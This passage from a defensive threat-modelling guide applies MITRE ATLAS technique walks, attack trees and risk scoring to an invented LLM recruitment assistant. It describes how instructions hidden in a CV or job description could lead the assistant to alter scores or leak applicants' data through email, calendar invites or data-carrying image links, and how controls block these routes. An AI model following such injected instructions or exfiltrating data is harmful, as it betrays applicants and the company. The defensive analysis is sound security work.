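The July data file contains most of the definitions needed for the invented assistant's walk, but four of the techniques below have identifiers from later in the catalogue.

*Agentic & Infrastructure Attacks*, an unofficial guide, describes AML.T0070 as putting malicious content into the store of documents an application searches. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* divides AML.T0080 into planting text in an agent's memory and planting it in the current conversation, or thread. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers sensitive data that leaves through the values passed to a tool, such as the body of an email. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers attackers who tamper with a tool an agent already uses, for example by rewriting its description or redirecting its output.

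Here are ten entries from the invented company's walk:

| Technique | Access an attacker needs | Attack vector in the invented assistant | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0051.001 LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | A way to put text into the LLM's input | An applicant hides instructions in a CV | **Applies and open.** Anyone can upload a CV |
| AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation | Influence over the LLM's output | A hidden instruction makes the assistant raise one score or edit another applicant's record | **Applies and open.** The HR account can edit every record |
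| AML.T0086 Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Influence over the LLM's output, and a tool that sends data out | The assistant emails other people's details to the attacker | **Applies and open.** The email tool writes to any address without approval |
| AML.T0070 RAG Poisoning | Permission to edit job descriptions | Someone with a hiring manager's account adds instructions to a job description | **Applies and open.** Any hiring manager can edit any description |
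| AML.T0080 AI Agent Context Poisoning | A way to put text into the memory or the current session | A CV read early in a session lowers the scores of the candidates who follow | **Memory: not reachable.** The assistant has none between sessions. **Thread: applies and open.** One session covers many CVs |
| AML.T0110 AI Agent Tool Poisoning | Permission to change a tool or its description | A developer's stolen account adds a hidden copy address to the email tool | **Applies and controlled.** A second developer must approve each change; the team tested this in October |
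| AML.T0010.001 AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software | Control of a software package that the assistant uses | A malicious update to a package reads the tools' passwords | **Unknown.** The baseline record lists no packages. The internal tools team will generate a bill of materials by 20 November |
| AML.T0020 Training Data Poisoning | Influence over the LLM's training data | The LLM favours CVs that contain a secret phrase | **Provider's responsibility.** The company trains no models; the contract covers the provider's training data |
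| AML.T0034 Cost Harvesting | A way to make the LLM do a lot of work | Someone uploads thousands of very long CVs | **Unknown.** Nobody has checked for a spending limit. The head of recruitment will ask the provider by 13 November |
| AML.T0043.003 Craft Adversarial Data: Manual Modification | A way to choose what the LLM assesses | An applicant pads a CV with phrases from the job description | **Applies and open.** Nothing compares the claims in a CV with other evidence |

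Six of the ten techniques have an open verdict, and five of those six start with a CV. The first three rows describe one attack, the route from a stranger's CV to other people's data that the data-flow diagram suggested. The table lists them as if they were three equal problems, but the third does the most damage and depends on the other two. An attack tree can show this dependence.

Letting the assistant email only people who have applied for a job, the obvious response to the table's AML.T0086 entry, would not stop this attacker, who has applied for a job and would be on the list. Mandiant's test involved the same mistake, because an approved site was also a place that the attackers could use. A better rule would restrict what the assistant may put into an email, for instance by limiting it to fixed templates.

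AML.T0080 needs a separate verdict for each of its two variants. The assistant has no memory, so the memory variant is not reachable, but the thread variant needs no memory. The first CV is still in the LLM's context when it reads the tenth, so a line such as "candidates without a certificate from this college are unqualified" could affect all the later scores. A single verdict based on the assistant's lack of memory would have wrongly marked the whole technique as not reachable.

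The verdict on Training Data Poisoning would change if the company fine-tuned the LLM, because it would then own some of the training data. AML.T0034 could also become more serious, because one of its variants, Agentic Resource Consumption, uses injected instructions to make an agent repeat expensive tool calls. An attacker might then need one hostile CV instead of thousands.

The last row shows the risk of using the platform field to exclude techniques. Padding a CV with the right phrases gives the LLM no instructions, so it isn't an injection. The closest match in ATLAS is Craft Adversarial Data, which covers inputs altered to get a desired result from a model. MITRE tags that technique as predictive AI only, so a team that filtered the list to generative and agentic techniques would miss it, even though its LLM is doing a predictive job by scoring people. The filter is still useful for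 deciding what to look at first.

### Likelihood

ATLAS doesn't estimate how likely an attack is, and its maturity field is a weak substitute. A technique counts as realized after one real incident, so an attack that happened once gets the same label as one that happens every day. The label also describes AI systems in general, while the invented company wants to know about its own system.

Labels on related techniques can be hard to reconcile. MITRE rates AI Agent Tool Invocation as demonstrated, while PromptRiskDB lists Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation as realized, even though the second technique seems to require the first. The exfiltration entry also covers malicious tools that steal data during normal use, as the Postmark backdoor did, and attackers may have achieved the exfiltration only that way. In that case, the "realized" label might rest on a kind of attack that the company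 doesn't face, since the threat to its recruitment assistant is a hostile CV.

Some labels also seem out of date. The July file still rates indirect prompt injection as demonstrated, meaning that nobody has recorded its use in a real attack. Yet in March Mandiant responded to incidents linked to the criminal group TeamPCP, which used prompt injection against AI coding assistants and LLM-based security scanners. Those programs read other people's code, so the injections were probably indirect. The malicious injections that Google counted on the public web are further evidence that attackers are trying the technique, though not that they succeed.

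The team has to look outside the catalogue for a rough idea of likelihood. Help Net Security's account of Mandiant's work reports what testers found in companies' own systems. Prompt injection remained a primary way in, alongside older problems such as wrong file permissions and weak access controls. Mandiant sells security services and its clients are not a random sample, but its findings are still closer to the invented company's situation than a laboratory demonstration. The application's own test results would be better evidence.

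### Gaps in the catalogue

A technique walk can only find attacks that are already listed in ATLAS. A team that went through ATLAS in the summer of 2025 would have found no separate entry for poisoning an agent's memory or for stealing data through its tools, because MITRE added both that autumn. Researchers already knew such attacks were possible, so the team would have missed them only if it had relied on the catalogue alone.

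Coverage also depends on who contributes. Banks, security vendors and large technology companies took part in the latest phase of work, and Zenity specialises in agents. Attacks that matter to those organisations will tend to appear early and in detail. Recruitment has received less attention, and no entry describes someone distorting a ranking of people.

ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, so it leaves out accidents. Mandiant's report describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. The nearest ATLAS entry is Cost Harvesting. A team that considered it only as an attack could reasonably decide that nobody would bother, then suffer the same loss by accident.

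The walk will also miss a mix-up between two applicants with the same name. To catch such cases, the team can add a question to every row asking whether the same thing could happen without an attacker. For AML.T0070 it could, because a hiring manager can also spoil a job description by mistake.

ATLAS only partly covers misuse by authorised people. For example, a recruiter can look up an ex-partner's application without prompt injection, but the ATLAS entry for agent tool invocation focuses on outsiders who gain access to tools. An abuse case describes the recruiter's behaviour more naturally.

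Some entries, by contrast, are of little use to a company that rents its LLM. Examples include altering a model's weights, hiding malware in a model file, and changing the templates that a model file uses to assemble its input, which MITRE added on 31 July 2026. The invented company has no model file, so it can assign all of these to the provider in a few minutes. A company that downloads and runs its own model must examine each one properly.

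The company using a hosted model should still read these entries before handing them over to the provider. AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) concerns people who send requests to a model, and it matters to the company as well as the provider because, as MITRE points out, applications built on the same model share its weaknesses. An attacker could rent the same LLM as the invented company, test hostile CVs on it privately until one worked, and then upload that CV once, leaving no failed attempts in the company's logs. The provider could look for suspicious behaviour, but only the company can limit what a successful CV achieves.

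### The pull towards box-ticking

Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) recommends that teams assess the catalogue, a more cautious rating than a recommendation to adopt it. The consultancy found that, without a shared vocabulary, people often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise, and it thinks ATLAS can help. This is plausible for teams that previously recorded only "AI risk: high". But teams can also turn ATLAS into a checkbox exercise by filling in a row for each of its 101 techniques.

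MITRE has seen the same problem with ATT&CK. Security teams often measure how many ATT&CK techniques their detection rules cover. Sundar's centre studied 144 rules for Windows logs and found that matching rules to techniques doesn't show how deep or how good the coverage is. A rule matched to a technique may catch only one crude version of it. "Applies and controlled" can be wrong in the same way, since a control may block hidden white text in a CV but miss the same instruction in the file's metadata.

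Some signs of a poor walk are easy to spot. The reasons repeat the ATLAS definitions without mentioning any part of the application. No row says "unknown", although the baseline record has gaps. Every technique in a group has the same verdict, or the only person who judged a control is the one who built it. A reviewer can pick five rows at random and ask someone to demonstrate each one, by carrying out the attack in a test copy or pointing to the setting that prevents it. If two of the five cannot be demonstrated, the rest of the table needs another look.

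Reporting a percentage makes matters worse. "We have addressed 94% of ATLAS" can give a false impression of safety, because most of the 94% could be techniques that were never reachable. For the invented company, a single open row, AML.T0086, matters more than all the provider's rows together.

### Walking ATT&CK as well

The invented assistant runs on ordinary software, so attackers can ignore the LLM altogether. A flaw in the careers page could let someone read the whole CV folder. Someone could also guess the password of the older HR account and go straight to the applicant database. ATLAS includes some techniques of this kind, such as Valid Accounts and Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049), but it covers only a selection of those in ATT&CK. MITRE designed the two catalogues to complement each other.

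ATT&CK is much larger than ATLAS. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part that covers companies' IT systems had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026. Walking through all of it for each application would waste time. Most of the work would be the same for every application on the same servers, and an organisation's security team has often done that shared work already.

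The application's team can concentrate on what the application adds. For the invented assistant, this is the upload page, the HR account, the passwords that the tools use and the connection to the LLM provider. The team looks through ATT&CK for techniques that affect these four things and gives each technique one of the same five verdicts. It can refer to the security team's existing work for everything else, if that work covers the relevant servers.

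When ATLAS borrows a technique from ATT&CK, its entry gives the ATT&CK identifier, such as T1078 for Valid Accounts, so the two walks can share a row. The tactics do not match as closely. According to MITRE's April *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment that month, but ATLAS version 2026.07 still has Defense Evasion as a single tactic. A team that keeps both walks in one table should therefore match rows by technique, because sorting them by tactic would put the same attack in two places.

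## Building attack trees for an LLM application

An attack tree can join the first three rows of the invented company's technique walk in one diagram. The attacker's goal is at the root, and the team divides the branches below it until each end point, or leaf, is a single testable action.

### Alternatives and requirements

Attack trees are adapted from fault trees, which safety engineers use to trace how a system could fail. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) credits Weiss with the first version for security, a 1991 tree for gaining administrator rights on a Unix computer, and traces the name "attack trees" to a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues. The US National Security Agency sponsored the working group behind that paper, according to *Attack Tree Origins*, a page by Amenaza Technologies, which sells attack tree software. The cryptographer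 Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 1998 paper, made the method widely known in 1999.

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) starts with a thief who wants to open a safe. The thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or exploit a faulty installation. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief has to listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say the combination aloud, so eavesdropping is an AND node.

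Schneier then marks each leaf as possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR node is possible if any of its children is, and an AND node only if all of them are. In the example, the only possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner.

### When two trees mean the same thing

Schneier gave no formal definition of what a tree means. Mantel and Probst (2019) recall that researchers criticised this ambiguity, and that several later papers removed it. In the definition by Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, a tree stands for a set of attacks, each of which is a collection of leaves. An analyst finds the set by working up from the bottom:

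- A leaf gives one attack with one step.
- An OR node gives all the attacks of all its children.
- An AND node gives every combination that takes one attack from each child.

For example, a burglar must open a door AND either steal the key, force the lock or pick it. This tree gives three attacks, each with two steps. Two trees are equivalent if they give the same set of attacks, even if their structures differ.

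Mauw and Oostdijk also found two rules for rewriting attack trees. One merges an AND node directly under another AND node into the node above it. The other splits an AND node that contains a choice into a separate AND node for each alternative. They proved that these rules, applied in either direction, can turn one tree into another exactly when the two are equivalent. Two analysts with different-looking trees can therefore check whether they agree by listing the attacks in each tree.

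Whether two attack trees are equivalent also depends on what the analyst wants to know. In *Attack–Defense Trees*, Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2012) imagine an attacker who must open three doors with the same key. This is as feasible as opening one door, but it takes longer. Mauw and Oostdijk count repeated steps, so they treat opening one door and opening three as different attacks.

Their definition leaves out the order of steps. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) adds an ordered AND, whose children must happen in a fixed sequence, so reordering them describes a different attack. In the paper's example, an attacker uploads a list of trusted computers to a file server, uses that trust to run commands as an ordinary user, and then exploits a memory error to become administrator.

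### Building the tree in four levels

*MATRA*'s procedure gives a team a fixed set of levels to fill in:

1. The impact is the root. It is one of the severe harms from the team's ratings, and each such harm has its own tree.
2. The objectives are what an attacker must bring about for that harm to happen, whatever the method.
3. The techniques for achieving each objective come from catalogues such as ATLAS.
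4. The attack vectors under each technique should match paths on the data-flow diagram.

A technique walk has already supplied much of the last two levels, but a team that fills its tree only from the walk will miss any attacks the catalogue omits. In *Question 2*, a chapter of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's ATT&CK guide, an example team brainstorms a tree first, ties the branches to the data flows, matches them to catalogue techniques, and then adds branches for techniques it had missed. The invented company could combine the two approaches by asking someone who wasn't at the walk to draw a first tree from the diagram alone.

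In *Attack Trees*, a chapter of his book on threat modelling, Shostack (2014) suggests asking at every node whether there is another way it could happen. He also advises marking blocked branches instead of deleting them, so later readers can see that someone considered them.

His advice to use only OR nodes is harder to follow here, because data theft through an LLM needs an AND node. He also warns that indented outlines can easily leave readers unsure which lines are alternatives and which are all required. To avoid this, the trees below state in brackets after a goal whether the lines under it are alternatives or all required.

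### The two halves of data theft

*MATRA* splits data theft by an outsider into two objectives joined by AND: manipulating the LLM's behaviour and moving the data across the trust boundary. The attacker needs both, because taking control of the LLM yields no data if the output goes nowhere the attacker can see, and an open email tool is no use to an outsider who can't influence what the LLM writes.

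Other descriptions list three conditions. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists a similar three, but its third also includes changing data or settings. It advises against letting an agent with all three in one session work without supervision, such as human approval. *MATRA*'s two objectives assume access to the data, which is reasonable for an agent whose job is to read personal records.

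The attacker needs both halves, so the team only has to block one, but the way in is the harder one to block because the recruitment assistant has to read strangers' CVs, just as the agent in *MATRA*'s example has to read customers' emails. David C, who thinks injection may never be completely fixed, calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone with few privileges can trick into using its greater privileges for them. Malicious text is also harder to filter than it once was. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of persuasion that fraudsters use on people.

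Past fixes suggest blocking the route by which stolen data leaves the application. Willison lists data-theft flaws in more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT to Slack, and reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking that route. Vendors may have chosen this repair partly because it was the quickest. It also protects only against theft, so it would not stop an injection that raises a candidate's score.

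### The recruitment assistant's tree

In this tree for the invented company, the assistant is one way of losing the data, and the company's ordinary software is another:

```
Applicants' personal data leaves the company  [OR]

    A. Through the assistant  [AND, in this order]

        Objective 1: get instructions into the LLM's context  [OR]
            Indirect prompt injection
                1a  An applicant hides instructions in a CV
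            RAG Poisoning
                1b  Someone with a hiring manager's account adds
                    instructions to a job description

        Objective 2: get the data out  [OR]
            Exfiltration through a tool  [OR]
                2a  Email to an outside address
                2b  Calendar invitation to an outside guest
            Exfiltration through rendered output  [OR]
                2c  Image whose web address contains the data
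                2d  Link whose web address contains the data

    B. Around the assistant  [OR]
        3a  A flaw in the careers page exposes the CV folder
        3b  A stolen password for the HR account opens the database
        3c  The LLM provider leaks the inputs it receives
```

Leaf 2b comes from a question the team had not asked when drawing the data-flow diagram. According to the baseline record, the calendar tool creates events in recruiters' calendars. The team checks and finds that the tool also accepts guests' addresses, and that the calendar service emails the event's description to every guest. The team had dropped the calendars from its list of assets because losing them would do little harm, but an attacker could use them to steal another asset.

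Leaves 2c and 2d use the recruiters' chat window, which displays images and links from any address. An attacker hides an instruction for the LLM to include an image in its answer and write applicants' details into the image's web address. When the recruiter's browser tries to load the image, it sends that address to the attacker's server. A link works the same way, but only if the recruiter clicks it. *MATRA* found both routes in an agent that replies through the messaging service Telegram, which loads images automatically.

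By Mauw and Oostdijk's definition, branch A gives 2 × 4 = 8 attacks and branch B adds three:

| Path | Leaves | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1a, 2a | The upload page |
| 2 | 1a, 2b | The upload page |
| 3 | 1a, 2c | The upload page, and a recruiter who views the answer |
| 4 | 1a, 2d | The upload page, and a recruiter who clicks |
| 5 | 1b, 2a | A hiring manager's account |
| 6 | 1b, 2b | A hiring manager's account |
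| 7 | 1b, 2c | A hiring manager's account, and a recruiter who views the answer |
| 8 | 1b, 2d | A hiring manager's account, and a recruiter who clicks |
| 9 | 3a | A flaw in the careers page |
| 10 | 3b | The HR account's password |
| 11 | 3c | A breach at the provider |

The table and the tree are equivalent, but the tree makes it easier to choose controls. Letting only two people edit job descriptions would hinder paths 5 to 8 but not the four that start with a CV. Closing all four exits would block all eight paths through the assistant. Closing only three would leave two paths open, so a partial fix is much less effective. *MATRA*'s agent had the same problem, and needed both an allow-list for outgoing email and a filter for web addresses that carry data.

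The invented company would lose little by closing the routes through which data can leave. Ordinary code can write the emails and calendar entries from fixed templates, and the chat window can show answers as plain text.

Limiting the HR account to the applicants for one post would also help, because an attacker could no longer reach the whole database. But the assistant reads many CVs in one session, so other candidates' details are already in the LLM's context when the hostile CV arrives. Keeping them out would require a separate session for each CV.

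In branch A, the instructions must arrive before the data leaves, so another possible control is for the code to switch off every exit as soon as the LLM reads its first CV. Meta describes a similar one-way switch, in which an agent browses the web first and then loses outside communication before it opens internal systems. The invented assistant emails candidates after reading the CVs, so a separate program would have to send those emails.

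Branch B contains attacks that a team can overlook when it focuses on the LLM. Schneier drew an attack tree for PGP, an email encryption program, when its users were worried about the length of their encryption keys. The tree included far easier attacks than breaking the encryption, such as recording the victim's keystrokes.

### Adding defences to the tree

Attack-defence trees add the defender's moves to an attack tree. In the version by Kordy and colleagues, any node can have one child of the opposite type, so a defence can counter an attack and a new attack can counter that defence. In their example, a company requires strong passwords to stop attackers guessing dictionary words, but employees then write the passwords on notes or reuse them elsewhere, which gives attackers new routes.

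The technique walk showed that an applicant could get round an email allow-list. In the tree, that exchange goes under leaf 2a:

```
2a  Email to an outside address
    Defence: the tool writes only to people who have applied
        Attack: the attacker applies and so joins the list
            Defence: code writes the message from a fixed template
```

A plain attack tree with 2a marked "blocked by allow-list" would have hidden the third line. Drawing the defence as a node prompts the team to ask how an attacker could get around it.

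### A tree with no attacker

The root of a tree can also be an accident. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists both prompt injection and errors that build up over several steps as causes of harmful agent actions.

In *MATRA*'s example, a developer asks an agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The LLM writes a database command that leaves out the word "unpaid", so the agent cancels the paid bookings too. Customers receive cancellation notices and the payment system tries to refund them.

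This harm also has two parts joined by AND: a mistaken output and a permission that lets it take effect. A command with a syntax error would have changed nothing, and neither would one that only read data. *MATRA*'s remedy is to give the agent a database account that can't write. The recruitment assistant has to write scores, so its team needs to look more closely at the second half:

```
The assistant changes the wrong applicant's record  [AND]

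    The LLM writes a mistaken tool call  [OR]
        a  It confuses two applicants with the same name
        b  It copies the wrong applicant number from a list

    The call takes effect  [AND]
        c  The HR account may edit that record
        d  No code compares the record with the CV under assessment
```

Nobody can rule out a or b. Adding the missing check in d would stop both mistakes from reaching the database. Limiting the HR account to one post would help less, because two people with the same name may have applied for the same post. Neither measure would catch a wrong score in the right record, because that would look like the assistant's normal work.

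An OR node means something slightly different in this tree because nobody chooses between a and b, whereas an attacker with two options can take the easier one. This affects how a team should estimate how likely a and b are. Horne, Mauw and Tiu point out in *The Attacker Does not Always Hold the Initiative* that the environment or a defender makes some of the choices in a tree.

### Where attack trees break down

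An attack tree contains only the attacks that somebody thought of. Schneier acknowledges that there is always a chance the analyst forgot one, and recommends passing the tree to other people, possibly over several months. The invented team's first draft had no leaf 3c. A colleague found the missing attack by checking the tree against every arrow that leaves the company on the data-flow diagram, including the one to the LLM provider.

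A tree generated by software can be complete only relative to the catalogue it is built from. *How hard can it be?* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg et al., 2024) describes a method that generates trees for every attack campaign in ATT&CK and covers every technique recorded there. The four levels make it easy to see where a new technique belongs. If MITRE adds a new way of hiding instructions in documents, the team knows to look under objective 1 in each tree.

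The number of paths also grows much faster than the number of leaves. Branch A has six leaves and eight paths. If the assistant started reading applicants' replies to its emails, the tree would gain one leaf and four paths. An application with ten ways in and ten ways out would have 20 leaves and 100 paths, too many to examine one by one. Shostack advises keeping each tree to a page and turning large branches into trees of their own.

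Those trees often overlap. Objective 1 also makes up half of the tree for false scores and half of the tree for fraudulent emails to applicants. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) describes the same overlap in an LLM healthcare assistant, where a hijacked user session can lead to either unsafe medical guidance or leaked records. If the team copies the shared branch into each tree, it has to update every copy when the branch changes. The team can instead draw the branch once and point to it from several places, but the diagram is then a graph rather than a tree.

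Mauw and Oostdijk allow shared branches as long as they form no loops. Kordy and colleagues decided against them because a shared node can have more than one meaning. In their example, two nodes labelled "window" could refer to one window or to two. A hiring manager's stolen password raises the same question in the invented company's trees, since an attacker who steals it once can use it for several goals. Shared nodes can also slow calculations on very large diagrams, but for a tree that fits on a page the ambiguity matters more.

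Long conversations are the hardest to represent in an attack tree. *MATRA*'s data theft happens within a single turn of the agent, which suits a tree well. But an attacker can also send a message, read the reply and adjust the next message, perhaps dozens of times, and a tree has no loops to represent this. An ordered AND can represent a known sequence, such as one CV that plants a false rule and a later CV that exploits it, but not an unknown number of attempts.

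*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) deals with this by describing an attack as the agent's current state plus the hostile text in a single LLM call. A team can use the same approach by writing the state into the leaf, for example "a CV from earlier in the session has already planted a false rule".

Applications with several agents may need an attack graph, which follows an attack from one component to the next, instead of a tree. *ATAG* (2025) extends an existing attack-graph tool and demonstrates it on two such applications. Nagaraja and Bahsi chose trees because attack graphs need details such as known flaws and network access rules, which a team often lacks until late in development. Trees are therefore easier to start with while an application is still being designed.

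## Scoring attack trees and comparing controls

The attack tree for the invented recruitment assistant shows which controls block which paths. A team that can implement only one control also needs to know how much each would reduce the risk. Scoring methods give every leaf a value and set rules for carrying the values up to the root. The team can then change the values of the leaves that a control affects and compare the root's value before and after. *MATRA* does this with three grades, while Nagaraja and Bahsi use numbers from a standard scale for software flaws.

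### MATRA's three grades

A team using MATRA makes two judgements about each attack vector. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill that the vector demands:

| Attacker's capability | Vector needs low skill | Vector needs moderate skill | Vector needs high skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| High | High | High | High |

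Residual success likelihood is the chance that the vector works despite the existing controls. If no control applies, it is high. A second table combines the two judgements into the vector's likelihood:

| Capability fit | Low residual success | Moderate residual success | High residual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

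The team takes the highest likelihood within each objective, because an attacker will choose the easiest route, and then the lowest of those across objectives, because the attacker has to achieve all of them. It multiplies that likelihood by the impact, counting low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3. A score of 9 is a very high risk, 6 is high, and 3 or 4 is moderate.

Accidents have no attacker whose skill the team could rate, so the team estimates how likely the mistake is to happen by itself. The vector's likelihood can't exceed that estimate.

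MATRA's worked example is a developer who runs an online booking service alone and uses an OpenClaw agent to answer customers' emails and query the live customer database. All three harms below have a high impact:

| Harm and source | Controls | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious customer steals other customers' data | None | High | 9 |
| | Container without network access | High | 9 |
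| | Container, email allow-list and output cleaning | Low | 3 |
| A competitor disrupts the database | None | High | 9 |
| | Query limits | Low | 3 |
| The agent corrupts booking records by accident | None | Moderate | 6 |
| | Read-only database role | Low | 3 |

The first score stays at 9 with the container because the exits through email and Telegram remain open, so the highest likelihood under that objective doesn't change.

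In the second case, the competitor hides an instruction in a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The agent then runs a query that pairs every booking with every other, which uses up the database's capacity and takes the service down. The query limits cap running time, estimated cost and the number of connections. The container would not help against this attack or the accidental corruption, because the agent has to reach the database to do its job.

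These results depend on skill ratings that are easy to dispute. In the second table, a control that reduces residual success to low still leaves a moderate likelihood if the capability fit is high. MATRA rates the competitor as moderately capable, which gives a high fit for any vector that needs low or moderate skill. The database risk therefore falls to 3 only if making the agent run a resource-intensive query takes high skill. If moderate skill is enough, the risk is 6.

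MATRA acknowledges that its likelihoods rest on expert judgement. It argues that this is acceptable because the grades are coarse and each one appears beside its leaf, where a colleague can challenge it.

### CVSS scores on the leaves

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and many security teams already use it to decide what to repair first. Part of the score, called exploitability, measures how easy a flaw is to attack. Nagaraja and Bahsi attach it to the leaves of attack-defence trees:

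E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors have fixed values in version 3.1 of the standard:

- AV is how close the attacker has to get. It is 0.85 for an attack over a network and falls to 0.2 for one that needs physical contact.
- AC is the complexity of the attack, 0.77 if low and 0.44 if high.
- PR is the access the attacker needs beforehand, 0.85 for none, 0.62 for an ordinary account and 0.27 for an administrator's.
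- UI is 0.85 if the attack needs no action from a legitimate user and 0.62 if it does.

An easy attack over the network, with no account and no help from a user, scores 3.89, the maximum.

Nagaraja and Bahsi score each leaf by finding a published flaw that resembles the attack step and copying its four ratings. If several flaws fit, they use the one that is easiest to exploit. Some LLM attacks have no published equivalent, and for those they adapt the ratings of a similar flaw and write down why. A team can therefore score an application before it is built.

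Each path in the trees has preconditions, which are alternative ways in, followed by an execution step such as a prompt injection. An OR node takes the highest exploitability among its children, and an AND node takes the lowest. An ordered AND takes the exploitability of the best way in or of the execution step, whichever is lower. Before that comparison, the method adjusts the execution step's complexity to match the majority of the ways in, and a tie counts as high.

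Impact enters only once, at the root:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a high loss counts as 0.56. The final score is the impact plus the path's exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. Adding impact at every step would count the same harm several times.

Nagaraja and Bahsi score a small attack path with two possible entry steps. The low-complexity step has an exploitability of 2.8 and the high-complexity step has 1.6, and they use the higher score. They take the execution step as 2.1 after the adjustment, so the path's exploitability is min(2.8, 2.1) = 2.1. A high loss of confidentiality adds 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, for a total of 5.7.

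### The healthcare assistant and the price of its defences

Nagaraja and Bahsi then scored attacks on an LLM healthcare assistant for three attacker goals: manipulating medical advice, leaking patient records and blocking access to them. Of the 15 attack branches, 13 scored 7.5. Intercepting web traffic scored 5.9, and flooding the assistant with prompts scored 6.5.

If a method gives nearly every attack the same score, a hospital can't use the scores to decide what to fix first. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute the similar scores to their assumptions that most of the attacks need only a network connection and that each goal has one high loss and no others. They recommend paying less attention to the score itself than to how much adding a defence changes it.

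For that comparison, they rate the cost of each defence from 1, a small change by one engineer, to 4, a programme across the whole organisation. These are the results for prompt injection aimed at medical advice, which has five ways in:

| Defence set | Path exploitability | Score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Tie sessions to users' devices | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Strengthen all five ways in | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
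| Guard the LLM's input and prompt | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Strengthen all five and require human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Protecting only the users' devices achieves little because four other ways in remain. Human approval of important actions does not change the score in the last row, because the lower of the two values was already 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this result useful because it stops a team from paying twice for the same reduction, though they would still keep approval as a safety net. Approval is redundant only if the first set of controls works as well as its rating suggests.

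Controls are better value on a second path, in which an attacker manipulates the software that assigns the assistant's tasks. Restricting which tasks can run, and in what order, brings the score to 5.3 at a cost level of 2–4. Strengthening the entry points as well has a cost level of 3–4 and leaves the score at 5.3.

The row for guarding the input is suspect because it rests on an assumption. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat measures such as marking off untrusted text as raising attack complexity from low to high, which cuts the execution step's exploitability by 43%. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a warning in the prompt on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, as it summarised text containing a hidden tool call. Within ten tries, the model obeyed 99.6% of the time without the warning and 99.4% with it. Large commercial LLMs resist much better, but the size of the benefit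 still has to be measured.

Logging, alerts and key rotation don't affect these scores, so a team that ranked controls by score alone would never choose them. They limit the damage after a break-in but don't make the attack any harder, which is why Nagaraja and Bahsi treat them separately.

### Rules that distort the score

Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative to count ties as high complexity, but this lowers the score because high complexity means a harder attack. Their small path has such a tie, with one high-complexity way in and one low-complexity way in. Counting it as low would have raised the execution step from 2.1 to about 3.7, the path to 2.8, and the total from 5.7 to 6.4.

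The majority rule can also lower the score when only one of two ways in has been strengthened. In another of their examples, both ways in have low complexity, and the execution step, which needs an ordinary account, has an exploitability of 2.84. Strengthening one way in creates a tie between low and high complexity, so the step is rated as high complexity and its exploitability drops to 1.62. If the other way in scores at least 2.84 and the impact is 3.60, the total falls from 6.5 to 5.3, even though the attack is no harder for someone using that other way in.

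A team can avoid both problems by scoring each attack vector separately, with its own complexity, and taking the highest result. MATRA's rule already works this way, so strengthening one vector leaves the objective's likelihood unchanged while an equally easy one remains.

Taking the highest value ignores the added risk from other routes. Suppose three independent paths each have a 0.3 chance of success. The maximum is 0.3, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. MATRA acknowledges that its rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact. It therefore recommends that teams also examine the full attack surface, meaning every feasible vector, but gives no formula for scoring it.

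The size of the error depends on what the paths share. Three paths that start with the same hostile CV and end in exits that always work will succeed or fail together, so the maximum is exactly right. For most trees, the true figure lies between the maximum and the figure for paths that share nothing.

Taking the lowest value at an AND node errs in the other direction. Two independent steps that each have a 30% chance of success have only a 9% chance of both succeeding, but the rule gives 30%. The two errors may partly cancel out in a large tree, but nobody can tell by how much without probabilities for the leaves.

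Some harm doesn't appear on any single path through an attack tree. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an injected log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service down. A team can score this by writing the repetition into the leaf, for example "restarts the service more than three times in an hour".

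### Repeated attempts

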